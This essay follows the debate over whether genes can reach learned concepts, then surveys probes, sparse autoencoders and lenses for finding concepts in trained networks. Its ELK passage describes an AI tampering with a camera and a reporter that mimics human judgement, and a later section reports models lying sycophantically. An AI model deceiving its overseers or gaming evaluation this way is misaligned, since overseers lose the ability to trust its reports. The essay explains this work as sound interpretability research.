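Both examples begin with something the brainstem can detect by sight, sound or smell. Rita's remark about politics came with no such cue. It hurt because it implied that she thought Byrnes was stupid. For cases like this, he proposes the transient empathetic simulation, in which a person briefly and involuntarily feels something of what another person seems to be feeling.

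He derives it from the Thought Assessor for cringing. Over the years, this readout has learned to signal a cringe in response to a punch in one's own stomach. Suppose it gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the patterns "me", "stomach" and "punch", so that its output is 1 when all three are active. When someone else gets punched in the stomach, "stomach" and "punch" are still active, so the output is 2/3. The Steering Subsystem then receives a weaker cringe signal, even though nothing has happened to its own body.

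A genetically specified circuit could combine this echo with the person's own state, how much the person likes or admires the other, and innate cues that a human is present. In Byrnes's oversimplified version of envy, the circuit issues a negative reward if someone else is happy and the person is not. A schadenfreude circuit would reward the echo of a rival's suffering. Neither circuit needs the address of "rival" or "promotion", and neither receives those concepts as input. They receive only a signal that someone who matters to the person feels good or bad.

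The example of the gosling's lawn suggests a problem with this idea. When someone else gets punched and the observer's own body has no reason to cringe, the cringe readout's correct output is 0. A readout that keeps learning should therefore learn to output 0 in these cases, and the echo would disappear. Byrnes says he is glossing over various issues with the idea, but he considers them solvable.

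His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (third version, May 2026) sketches a fuller account that combines visual heuristics in the superior colliculus (the mammalian counterpart of the optic tectum), supervised learning in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that direct attention and change the learning rate. The brainstem could in principle preserve the echo by slowing learning when the readout would otherwise unlearn it.

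Byrnes's reasons for believing in these echoes are mostly indirect. The echoes match his introspection, since he feels especially proud at the exact moment he imagines a friend being impressed. They would also arise automatically if the rest of his model were correct, and he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. He also says he is close to a first concrete example, the drive to feel liked or admired. If that example works, genes can respond to something very like status without a status detector.

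There is better evidence for the general design than for any of these circuits. An article in Asterisk describes how a young songbird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of the bird's dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond when a note comes closer to the tutor's version or further from it. Because the bird had to learn the tutor's song, its reward depends on something that was not in its genes. Innate circuitry is clearly using learned content here, though a remembered sound is much simpler than a concept like status. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of its mushroom body, as we would expect if it trained many separate readouts. According to the same article, Byrnes's specific hypotheses still lack full biological and algorithmic detail.

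### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell objected to Turner that evolution must have solved information inaccessibility repeatedly, because learned circuits always had to work with older innate ones. He calls the general solution proxy matching. Genes build a simple circuit, the proxy, whose activity roughly correlates with that of the concept they need to reach. At some stage of development, the brain connects the learned circuit that best matches the proxy, and this circuit gradually replaces the proxy. Byrnes's scheme instead uses the innate detector to supply a training signal.

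Suppose a chick's proxy responds to large moving things nearby and is active in 50 of 100 moments. The table compares it with three learned patterns, each also active in 50 of the 100 moments.

| Learned pattern | Proxy active while the pattern is on | Proxy active while the pattern is off | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.8 |
| Wind in the reeds | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.2 |
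| Any large moving thing | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1.0 |

The proxy is wrong about the mother in ten moments out of 100, but it still matches the learned pattern for "mother" far better than the one for "wind in the reeds". Once connected, the "mother" pattern doesn't repeat the proxy's errors, so a crude circuit can lead to a much better one.

The last row of the table shows the problem. If the chick has also learned a general concept of large moving things, that concept matches the proxy perfectly, and the chick would become attached to cows as well. Cannell requires the proxy to distinguish its target from all other valid targets, and the proposal depends mostly on this requirement. Genes could exclude general concepts by allowing only patterns for particular individuals, but this would require a way to identify those patterns. Timing might help, if the chick learns to recognise its mother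 before it forms the general concept.

Cannell thinks the known failures of imprinting support his account. A chick raised without its parents can attach itself to a human or a glider, since these also look like large moving things that stay nearby. Once the learned circuit has taken over, the chick follows only its actual parents or a very good imitation. He explains a failure of incest avoidance the same way. If the brain uses childhood familiarity as its proxy for kinship, relatives who grew up apart should lack the usual inhibition. Jealousy might need two steps. Attraction would first pick out a person, and signs such as smiles and eye contact would then help pick out the concept "this person is attracted to someone else".

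He doesn't think fear of death needs a proxy. Death removes every ability to act, so an agent that learns to keep its options open will avoid it anyway. Innate reactions to loud noises and cliffs protect a child who hasn't learned this yet.

Turner asked what the proxy could be for a concept like "someone is cheating me". He thought none of the candidates he came up with, such as detecting the physical signs of anger, plausibly explained why people care so consistently about punishing cheats. He also pointed out that the examples of imprinting all involve things the senses detect directly, so the information was never inaccessible. Another commenter suggested that genes could have the brain store the face it sees most in early childhood, or the faces of people who smell like amniotic fluid. Turner agreed that genes could do this, but doubted that it would locate the learned concept of family.

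Turner and Cannell also mean different things by success. Turner wants a mechanism that locates a learned concept reliably, while Cannell claims only that proxy matching is reasonably reliable when the early environment is normal. That may be enough for evolution, which, as one commenter noted, can work even if some minds don't turn out right. The designers of a single very powerful AI have less room for error.

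A chain of proxies could reach concepts further removed from the senses. Asterisk describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant has an innate detector for one object causing another to move. Whatever usually does the moving is labelled "hand". The model also has an innate face detector, and it learns to tell where a person is looking from the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands. From there, a child could learn to pay attention to the same things as its parents. However, each link relies on the ones before it. If four links each worked in 90% of children, independently, all four would work in only 66%.

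Imprinting may not require genes to locate a concept. Pope suggests that a simple circuit attaches good feelings to certain clusters of visual features in the animal's early surroundings. The animal then learns the concept "mother" because it helps to predict and obtain those feelings. One commenter contrasted this with proxy matching, in which the innate signal ends up connected to the learned concept itself, and saw no reason why natural selection shouldn't favour both. The two would be hard to tell apart by watching a gosling follow its mother, but when she is out of sight, only a connection to the concept would let the innate circuitry detect that the gosling was thinking about her.

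Genes can influence what an animal learns even more loosely, by directing its attention. According to another comment on Turner's post, newer research suggests that people pay extra attention to snake-like shapes, which makes them more likely to learn to fear snakes. If so, the fear that people often cite as hardwired is learned, and only the shape and the tendency to look at it are innate.

### Concepts that grow up attached to the body

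Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks the proposals so far get the order wrong by assuming that the cortex first learns concepts and that something then has to connect them to innate reactions. In a review of Turner's post *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, he calls it influential but confused in several places, mainly because it neglects how much control circuitry evolution had built before there was a cortex. Even organisms without a nervous system find food, avoid danger and reproduce. Kulveit argues that when the cortex evolved, genes could reuse these older systems and didn't need to find goals in a learned world model.

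The link, on his account, is interoception, the sensing of the body's own state, such as its temperature and hormone levels. Kulveit works with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and also acts to make some of its predictions come true. A simplified version of what such a brain minimises is

error = Σ(*s*ᵢ − predicted *s*ᵢ)² + Σ(*b*ₖ − predicted *b*ₖ)²

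where the *s*'s are signals from the outside world and the *b*'s are signals from the body. Suppose *b*₁ is the heart rate, and the older systems raise it when a lion is near. To reduce the error, the learned pattern for lions has to influence the predicted heart rate. The signal *b*₁ arrives on a line whose place the genes determine, so the lion concept comes with a connection to a fixed address. Kulveit concludes that learned models are bound to the older systems by default and that not much is left to bind. Genes can then set a goal by fixing one of the predictions, for instance that the body will not be hungry, and the brain learns whatever behaviour makes this true.

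He says that anyone can check this by thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, because the thought alone sets off the body's fear response. This shows that some learned concepts are connected to innate circuits, but it doesn't distinguish his explanation from Byrnes's, in which a Thought Assessor has learned to predict fear. The two explanations are closer than the tone of the debate suggests, since both rely on learning to predict an innate signal that has a fixed location.

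Turner agreed that much control circuitry came before the cortex and that his post should have discussed it. But he asked whether anyone knows that genes can access mental models in this way, or whether it is just plausible. He expected some such access to occur, but said he knew of no evidence that would justify confidence about abstract concepts.

Access through the body is also coarse. A lion, an armed stranger and a final exam can all make the heart race, so a racing heart can signal that something alarming is coming but not what it is. Concepts with no characteristic effect on the body, which may include sunk costs, would not be bound at all. Nobody learns from experience what dying does to the body. A fear of death could still come from pain, illness and danger, which do affect the body, but then the innate circuits would be responding to signs of those things and not to the concept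 of death. Kulveit claimed that genes can point to sex and family love relatively easily through bodily signals, but another participant in the discussion did not see how these signals made love of family any easier to build.

### A coarse world model that learning refines

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of agents, proposes that some concepts are innate. In her view, the genome supplies a coarse world model with just enough in it to define whatever the reward depends on. For humans, this would include the concept of other people. Learning adds detail to the model but never replaces it.

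Kosoy calls the innate part an "ontological infra-POMDP". A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent in a world it can't fully see. It specifies the world's possible states, how likely each action is to change one state into another, and what the agent observes in each state. "Infra" refers to Kosoy's extension of probability theory, which allows an agent to work with a whole set of probability distributions when it doesn't know enough to choose one.

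Let *S*₀ be the set of coarse states and *S* the set of detailed states that the agent comes to distinguish. Each detailed state belongs to exactly one coarse state, which a function π picks out. The reward for a detailed state *s* is then

*R*(*s*) = *r*(π(*s*))

where *r* is an innate rule that assigns a reward to each coarse state. Suppose the coarse model distinguishes only "someone is with me" from "I am alone". A child later learns to distinguish her sister, her teacher and a stranger, and π assigns all three to "someone is with me". If *r* rewards company, it rewards all three, including people whom no gene could have described.

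In this scheme, the reward depends on a real concept, not just on its sensory signs. However, genes can't use any concept that exists only in the detailed model. For example, they could not reward the company of a sister more than that of a stranger unless the coarse model already contained kinship. The scheme would also fail if the child came to understand the world in a way that didn't fit the innate categories, because π would then have no sensible value.

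Kosoy avoids Turner's conclusion by rejecting his premise that the cortex learns its concepts from something like a random start. In her theory, the brain has a few concepts at birth. Her reasons are mathematical. She finds the theory simple, it meets several conditions she considers natural, and she can prove theorems with it. She calls it her best current guess and leaves open under what conditions such an agent can learn successfully. Pope objected that a brain could come to behave as a simple theory of agency describes without any genes for the theory, since many learning processes might converge on it. We can't tell from the infant scans who is right, because even a two-month-old has had plenty of time to learn.

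### What "directly" means

Whether these mechanisms contradict Turner depends on what he means by direct specification. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, complained that words like "inaccessible" and "intractable" were too strong for such a complex topic. He found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with Turner and Pope's claims or only with their wording, since what one person calls a "roundabout method" another might call "directly specifying". Turner pointed to his definition, a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death and not otherwise. He had considered writing "seem inaccessible" in the title but kept the stronger wording because he believed it was true.

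The definition specifies what the finished circuit should do, but not how much of it genes must build. In a Thought Assessor, for example, genes determine where the output goes and which signal trains it, while learning determines the weights of its inputs. If a trained Thought Assessor responds only to thoughts of one's mother, it does what Turner says genes cannot arrange, but he could reply that genes didn't hardcode it.

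His other examples suggest that he would. Edge detectors reliably form in early visual cortex, and he counts these as learned. Genes specify them only indirectly, together with the environment. Kosoy had suggested the opposite usage, in which genes effectively specify any algorithm that human brains reliably arrive at.

Kosoy also made a more basic criticism. To say that *A* specifies *B*, one has to say how to read *B* off from *A*, and with a suitable code any *A* specifies any *B*. Algorithmic information theory would ask for *K*(*B*|*A*), the length of the shortest program that outputs *B* when given *A*. Kosoy thought the case of genes allowed something more concrete. A genome *g* and an environment *e* together produce a brain, *f*(*g*, *e*), and a function *h* extracts the property of interest, for instance how strongly the person fears death. One can then compare how much information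 *g* and *e* each carry about the result *T* = *h*(*f*(*g*, *e*)). The usual measure is mutual information:

*I*(*g*; *T*) = Σ *p*(*g*, *T*) log₂ [*p*(*g*, *T*) / (*p*(*g*)*p*(*T*))]

It is 0 if knowing the genome does not help predict the trait. Suppose there are two equally common genomes, 0 and 1, and two equally common environments, also 0 and 1, and that genome and environment are independent. The table shows three possible traits.

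| Rule for the trait | Information from the genome | Information from the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Present if the genome is 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Present if genome and environment differ | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Always present | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the middle row, genome and environment together completely determine the trait, but neither alone helps predict it. The last row is a bigger problem for a debate about human nature. If everyone fears death, the fear doesn't vary, so its mutual information with either cause is 0, whatever the mechanism.

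Kosoy's alternative measure can handle universal traits. It compares the fraction of possible genomes that would produce the trait with the fraction of possible environments that would. If almost any environment leads to a fear of death but only a tiny fraction of genomes does, the genome specifies that fear. The result depends on which genomes we choose to count as possible.

Both measures compare how much genes and environments contribute, so neither answers Turner's question of how genes could build a circuit that responds to a learned concept. A genome might account for nearly all the information about a value without specifying any such circuit, if it set up a learning process that produced the value in every normal environment.

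### What heritability can show

In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised shard theory's assumption that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random and learn from scratch. He argues that every psychological trait that reliably differs between people has proved heritable when studied, and that this is a problem for any theory of values that can't accommodate it. He does not claim that genes specify every synapse. The heart and liver develop according to an inherited plan even though genes do not specify the position of every cell in them.

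Much of the evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic differences that exist between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, a simple estimate of heritability is

*h*² = 2(*r*ₘ − *r*𝒹)

where *r*ₘ is the correlation of a trait between identical twins and *r*𝒹 the correlation between fraternal twins. Suppose identical twins' scores on a questionnaire about ambition correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3. The heritability is then 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in ambition among the people in the study.

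This figure measures differences between people but doesn't show how genes cause them. Suppose a gene variant makes praise slightly more rewarding. Over the years, its carriers learn that influential people receive more praise, and on average they become more ambitious. A twin study would correctly find that ambition is heritable, even though none of the genes involved built a circuit that detects thoughts of power. Byrnes even treats variation as a sign of innateness. People differ greatly in how much they want others to admire them, and some psychopaths seem hardly to want it at all. He sees this as more like innate differences in sensitivity to pain or hunger than like a learned strategy.

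One reply from shard theory is that mathematical ability also appears to be heritable, even though evolution seems unlikely to have built circuits for mathematics, which our ancestors rarely did. Genes might instead improve the learning settings in the brain regions that usually end up handling mathematics, or change how neurons there make their first random connections. The same could be true of biases and values. The example shows that a trait can be heritable without any gene having access to the concepts it involves, so heritability alone isn't evidence of direct access. Human values may still work differently from mathematical ability, because they probably faced much stronger selection.

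Miller's objection is more damaging to the view that people start out much the same and experience makes all the difference. Turner and Pope don't hold that view. One comment on *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal description of a program), while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. Thousands of lines leave plenty of room for inherited differences. They also make the theory hard to test, because its defenders can adjust so many settings to explain almost any pattern of inheritance after the fact.

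High heritability in one population also doesn't make a trait universal. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. In the 1960s, researchers tested people from 16 societies. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, whereas the results for San foragers in the Kalahari were consistent with no illusion. One proposed explanation is that people who grow up among right-angled walls and furniture learn to see corners in the drawing. Differences in susceptibility among the undergraduates might still be partly heritable.

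Another commenter proposed a more informative test, which is to look for genes with isolated effects. If a variant's only effect observable without a brain scan were to change how its carriers think about seeking power, the commenter would take this as a sign that genes have fine control at the level of that concept, however indirect the mechanism. By contrast, a variant that altered learning in general, or sensitivity to every kind of reward, should affect many other parts of a person's behaviour.

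The commenter acknowledged that it would be hard to verify that an effect was isolated, since researchers can only check the traits they think of measuring. An isolated effect could also have more than one cause. For example, a variant might strengthen the line from a single Thought Assessor to the reward circuits, so that its carriers cared more about admiration but were otherwise like everyone else. Genes would then influence something close to a concept through the readout's fixed output, without any information about which cells carry the concept. Pope replied that the mechanism is what matters for AI, because designers want to copy it. To identify it, researchers would have to trace the variant to the cells and connections it changes.

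## Finding a concept by examples after training

Specifying a concept by examples is one mechanism that designers could easily copy. A critic in the comments on Turner's post used trees as an illustration. Suppose genes had to connect some circuit to a person's tree neuron. They could encode a handful of tree pictures, and once the brain had formed, a search could pick the neuron that responds most strongly to them. The critic called this a dumb example and didn't believe that genes contain literal pictures. More generally, though, a rule can list conditions for a concept to meet, such as being active on certain inputs or changing over time in a certain way. The conditions can be rough, because the learned concept itself determines exactly what counts as a tree.

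The critic accepted claim A, saying explicitly that concepts have no fixed neural address. The proposal challenges claim B, that nobody can write a rule before training that reliably finds the concept afterwards. It resembles the rule that Turner's engineer could write with her hundred photographs of trees and hundred without. The photographs without trees matter because a unit whose activation is always 9 would respond more strongly to ten tree pictures than a unit whose activation is 5 for trees and 0 for everything else.

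Turner began *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* with the opposite view, that it seems hard to scan a trained network and find its concept of a tree. He granted that some genotype could in theory make such a search work, but compared the idea to AI alignment proposals that sound plausible because nobody has refuted them yet and usually fail when tried. He gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had built any circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After talking with Richard Ngo, he gave an 8% chance that genes access several interesting mental events, which he lowered to 3% in August 2022.

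The critic thought examples could pick out even the concept of death, as whatever follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other people who die unable to affect anything. Turner answered that many of the concepts in this description are inaccessible too. Pain reaches the brain through a fixed pathway, but the loss of all influence does not, so a second search would have to supply examples of it for the first. Another participant doubted that examples can pick out even moderately abstract concepts, because cultures differ so much in how they think of death. The critic replied that the search needs only a core that cultures share. People who believe in ghosts still accept that the dead have much less influence on the world, and the search would select whichever concept fits the examples best, whether or not that concept includes ghosts.

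Both sides cited evidence from children. Small children often endanger themselves without fear, as the critic would expect if an innate reaction can't begin until the concept forms. But adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and isn't a long sleep, whereas an innate reaction should set in soon after a child grasps the concept. Neither observation rules out the simpler possibility, which the critic conceded, that people who understand death fear it because of other things they already fear or want.

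The critic also thought that searching by example may work in people and in many current networks but could fail in a far more capable system, which might not have the concept. People treat a coin toss as chance because they can't calculate the air currents and the coin's rotation. A system that could calculate them might not need the idea of chance there. It might also have concepts too large for a human mind to hold at once. The critic therefore chose the second option in Turner's trilemma, that genes have a solution designers can't copy, but preferred to say that the human solution doesn't scale.

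### Fitting a probe

Engineers usually search for a direction instead of a single unit. They run the trained network on labelled examples, record the activations *a* in one layer, and fit a probe, which turns the activations into a probability that the concept is present:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*·*a* + *b*))

Here *v*·*a* is the reading along the direction *v*, and *b* is an offset. In a simple fitting method, *v* and *b* start at zero and change after each example. If the label *t* is 1 for a tree and 0 otherwise, then

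change in *v* = η(*t* − *p*)*a*, and change in *b* = η(*t* − *p*)

Suppose a tree photograph produces the activations (2, 1) and the learning rate η is 1. At first *p* is 0.5, so *v* becomes (1, 0.5) and *b* becomes 0.5. For the same photograph, *v*·*a* + *b* is now 3, and *p* rises to 0.95. The rule is nearly the same as the one for Byrnes's Thought Assessors, except that a person, rather than the brainstem, supplies the labels. A quicker way to choose *v* is to use the engineer's list of scores, which the engineer gets by subtracting one set of average activations from another.

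Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a random example of the concept a higher score than a random example of something else. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that gets everything backwards has an AUROC of 0.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the method to Alain and Bengio, who trained probes on two image networks. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell applied it to language models to detect whether a statement is true. Truth has since become a standard test case. It is a good one for claim B because truth is abstract and has no characteristic look or sound.

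Turner was right that an engineer needs to know something about how the network encodes a concept, but a rough guess often works. Linear probes, for example, rely on the assumption that the concept is a direction, which usually seems good enough. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would solve a problem, and replacing them with small neural networks mostly made little difference. With one reasoning model, though, the linear probe scored 0.64 and the small network 0.76.

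### What the photographs leave open

Two hundred photographs place at most 200 conditions on the probe. If the layer has 4,096 units, there are at least 3,896 independent directions *u* at right angles to the activations of every photograph. For each photograph,

(*v* + *u*)·*a* = *v*·*a*

so *v* and *v* + *u* give the same answers on all the examples. They can still disagree about a new photograph whose activations have a component along *u*. Fitting methods generally prefer small weights, and this preference selects one *v* from the many that fit, but it's no guarantee that the chosen one detects trees.

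The problem remains even if the engineer considers only concepts that the network is likely to have. In this table, she is choosing between four.

| Picture | Tree | Green | Outdoors | What a labeller would call a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak in a summer park | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Brown sofa in a living room | no | no | no | no |
| Green sofa in a living room | no | yes | no | no |
| Car in a car park | no | no | yes | no |
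| Lifelike plastic tree in a lobby | no | yes | no | yes |

If all her photographs are like the oak and the brown sofa, the four concepts fit equally well. The green sofa, labelled "no", excludes "green", and the car, also labelled "no", excludes "outdoors". Only the plastic tree distinguishes "tree" from "what a labeller would call a tree". But a labeller who sees only the photograph will label it "yes", which excludes "tree", the concept she wants. If she leaves that photograph out, both concepts remain.

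Having the same person label more photographs won't help, because the labels will always match what that person would say. Sending a botanist to touch the leaves would solve the problem for plastic trees. The problem is harder when the network has learned something that no available person can check.

### What the network represents and what a person would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this harder case. It imagines an AI guarding a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a camera's images and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge from the predicted video whether the diamond looks safe, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted results they would approve of. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them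 might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor's internal state must reflect the tampering, or it could not predict the misleading video.

The natural remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People provide the labels, using simple scenes that they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

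- The direct translator reads the predictor's internal state and translates it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in the room, the translator looks through the positions for the diamond.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

When people label the training scenes correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers, so training doesn't favor either reporter. If people mislabel a scene, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistake. But when the diamond has been stolen and the camera still shows it in place, only the direct translator reports the theft.

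The critic of Turner's post recognised that searching for trees by example is the simplest version of this training strategy, and that it relies on the reporter generalising in the right way. A reporter that learns "tree" corresponds to the direct translator, and one that learns "what a labeller would call a tree" corresponds to the human simulator.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses attempts to penalise the human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or depend more on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, so it should earn less reward. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation compatible with the video, then describe that situation. Its answers would vary with the internal state without revealing the information in it.

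*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if every piece of feedback is correct. An agent that simulates the evaluation process can do as well in training as an honest one, so a strategy that doesn't favour some capable agents over others may produce it. In one of the paper's examples, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall but not about sunshine, which nobody measured, so their feedback can't depend on whether the sun was shining.

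The theorem rules out being certain of success, but success is still possible. It also allows for strategies that examine how an agent arrives at its answers. A probe reads the network's internal state, but the problem still applies because engineers choose the probe's weights by how well its answers match human labels.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes for truth depend on what people expect to hear. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind scored above 0.95 on new statements of that kind and transferred well to the other four.

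The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with scores of about 0.55. For the first, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise and suggested an answer. If the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and they counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would score 1. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes tracked neither.

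When the researchers trained one probe on all the kinds of data together, it did well on all of them. So a general direction for truth existed, but no single kind of example was enough to find it. The model may not rely on this direction, however. Adding it to the activity of a smaller model, Llama-8B, made that model slightly worse at preferring correct answers to incorrect ones, while adding most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made it slightly better.

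Other work had already raised doubts about a general direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks mostly had cosines below 0.5 with each other and often failed to transfer. Ying and colleagues think the ordinary cosine is misleading here. Take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is −0.8, but if the second activation is always zero, they give identical readings. In their data, activity varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so most of a probe's weights hardly affect its answers. They used a corrected cosine that weights each direction by how much the activity varies along it:

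cos_Σ(*v*, *w*) = *v*ᵀΣ*w* / √((*v*ᵀΣ*v*)(*w*ᵀΣ*w*))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the activations vary together in the test data. The corrected cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The engineer could use the corrected cosine to estimate how well a probe will work on new data, but she needs the activations from that data first.

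Negation causes a different kind of failure. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements failed on statements containing "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the result depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple facts classified such facts almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards, but between the fourth and tenth layers they scored about 0 on the negated versions, labelling true statements false and false ones true. In the middle layers they classified both kinds correctly. An engineer who tested only on simple facts would have no reason to avoid the early layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, although it counts any score above 0.5 as success.

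When a probe fails on new data, the information is often still in the network. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one task did poorly on others, especially with long answers, but a new probe trained on each task could still do well. The relation between the activations and correctness had changed from one task to another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also found that probes on Google's models did poorly on long texts and conversations of several turns.

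Other probes have generalized well. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe for detecting a model's errors kept working without refitting when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting information. It beat the model's own confidence by 0.100 on average, and it did better in all six models for each change. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on whether conclusions follow from their premises. The model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although the right answer was "no" in half the cases. A probe on its activations scored 0.964 on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data, so the network did contain the distinction.

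Asking a more capable model what it believes may work almost as well as a more elaborate measurement. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many different responses. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power. But the inference uses only the model's responses, so it can't separate what a model believes from what it consistently says.

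### Choosing from a list of features

A probe can use any of infinitely many directions. A sparse autoencoder reduces the choice to a list of candidates, which it learns without labels. For each activation list *a*, it computes how active every feature is and then rebuilds *a* from the features' directions *d*:

*f*ᵢ = *s*(*e*ᵢ·*a* + *c*ᵢ)

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

The weights *e*ᵢ and the offset *c*ᵢ detect feature *i*, and *s* turns negative numbers into zero. In a basic version, training minimises

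|*a* − Σ*f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ|² + λΣ*f*ᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so only a few features are active at a time. A picture of an oak in a meadow might be reconstructed as 3 times a tree direction plus 2 times a grass direction. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate each feature most and writes a short description of the feature. The engineer can search the descriptions for "tree" or pick the feature that best separates her photographs.

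A list makes the search much easier in principle. If each photograph ruled out half of the remaining features, 17 photographs would be enough to pick one out of 131,072. But the right concept has to be on the list, and the list depends partly on the autoencoder's random seed.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary methods on 113 classification tasks. They chose the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a probe to those features alone. These probes beat ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the tasks. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, they often did worse than an ordinary probe.

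One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature whose description was "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. The researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature was most active in English and not active at all in French. The feature detected living rooms only in some languages, but its description didn't include that limit.

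Descriptions can also be wrong. A feature that identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature scored 0.82 at telling AI-written text from human text, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. An ordinary probe had the same fault, so the autoencoder was not the cause.

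On another task, detecting ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models judged 25% of the labels wrong. Many of the sentences on which one feature disagreed with the labels turned out to be mislabelled. Measured against the vote, the feature was only about as accurate overall as the original labels and the ordinary probe. It agreed with the corrected labels more often than the probe did on the mislabelled sentences, so it must have made more mistakes than the probe on the others. A probe has thousands of adjustable weights and can learn a labeller's mistakes, but a feature that already exists can't adapt to them. If this holds more widely, a list of features offers some protection against finding "what a labeller would call a tree", unless that concept is on the list too.

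*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for features that detect whether a question is answerable. Some single features transferred well to new datasets. Small changes in an ordinary probe's training data greatly changed how well it transferred.

### Starting from the word "tree"

With a language model, the engineer has a starting point that image networks lack. Before training, designers fix the model's vocabulary and give every token a number. If "tree" is token 4,321, the model receives the word at input 4,321, and its score for producing the word appears at output 4,321. The concept of a tree, in the layers between, has no such fixed address, but the engineer can look for it by working backwards from the output.

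The simplest way to find a concept after training is the logit lens. The model calculates its output scores by multiplying the final residual stream by a table *W*ᵤ, which has one row per token. The logit lens applies the same table to an earlier layer. This works reasonably well in late layers and less well in earlier ones, where the same content may lie along different directions.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the change of direction with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change in the residual stream *h*ℓ affects the final residual stream at the same position and later ones, and average this over 1,000 texts:

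*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final / ∂*h*ℓ

The direction for "tree" in layer ℓ is then the "tree" row of *W*ᵤ multiplied by *J*ℓ. If the row is (1, 0) and the later layers on average swap the two coordinates, the Jacobian lens gives the direction (0, 1). For the activity (0, 3), the logit lens gives 0 and the Jacobian lens gives 3.

To test the directions, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the activity along the "Soccer" direction with activity along the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

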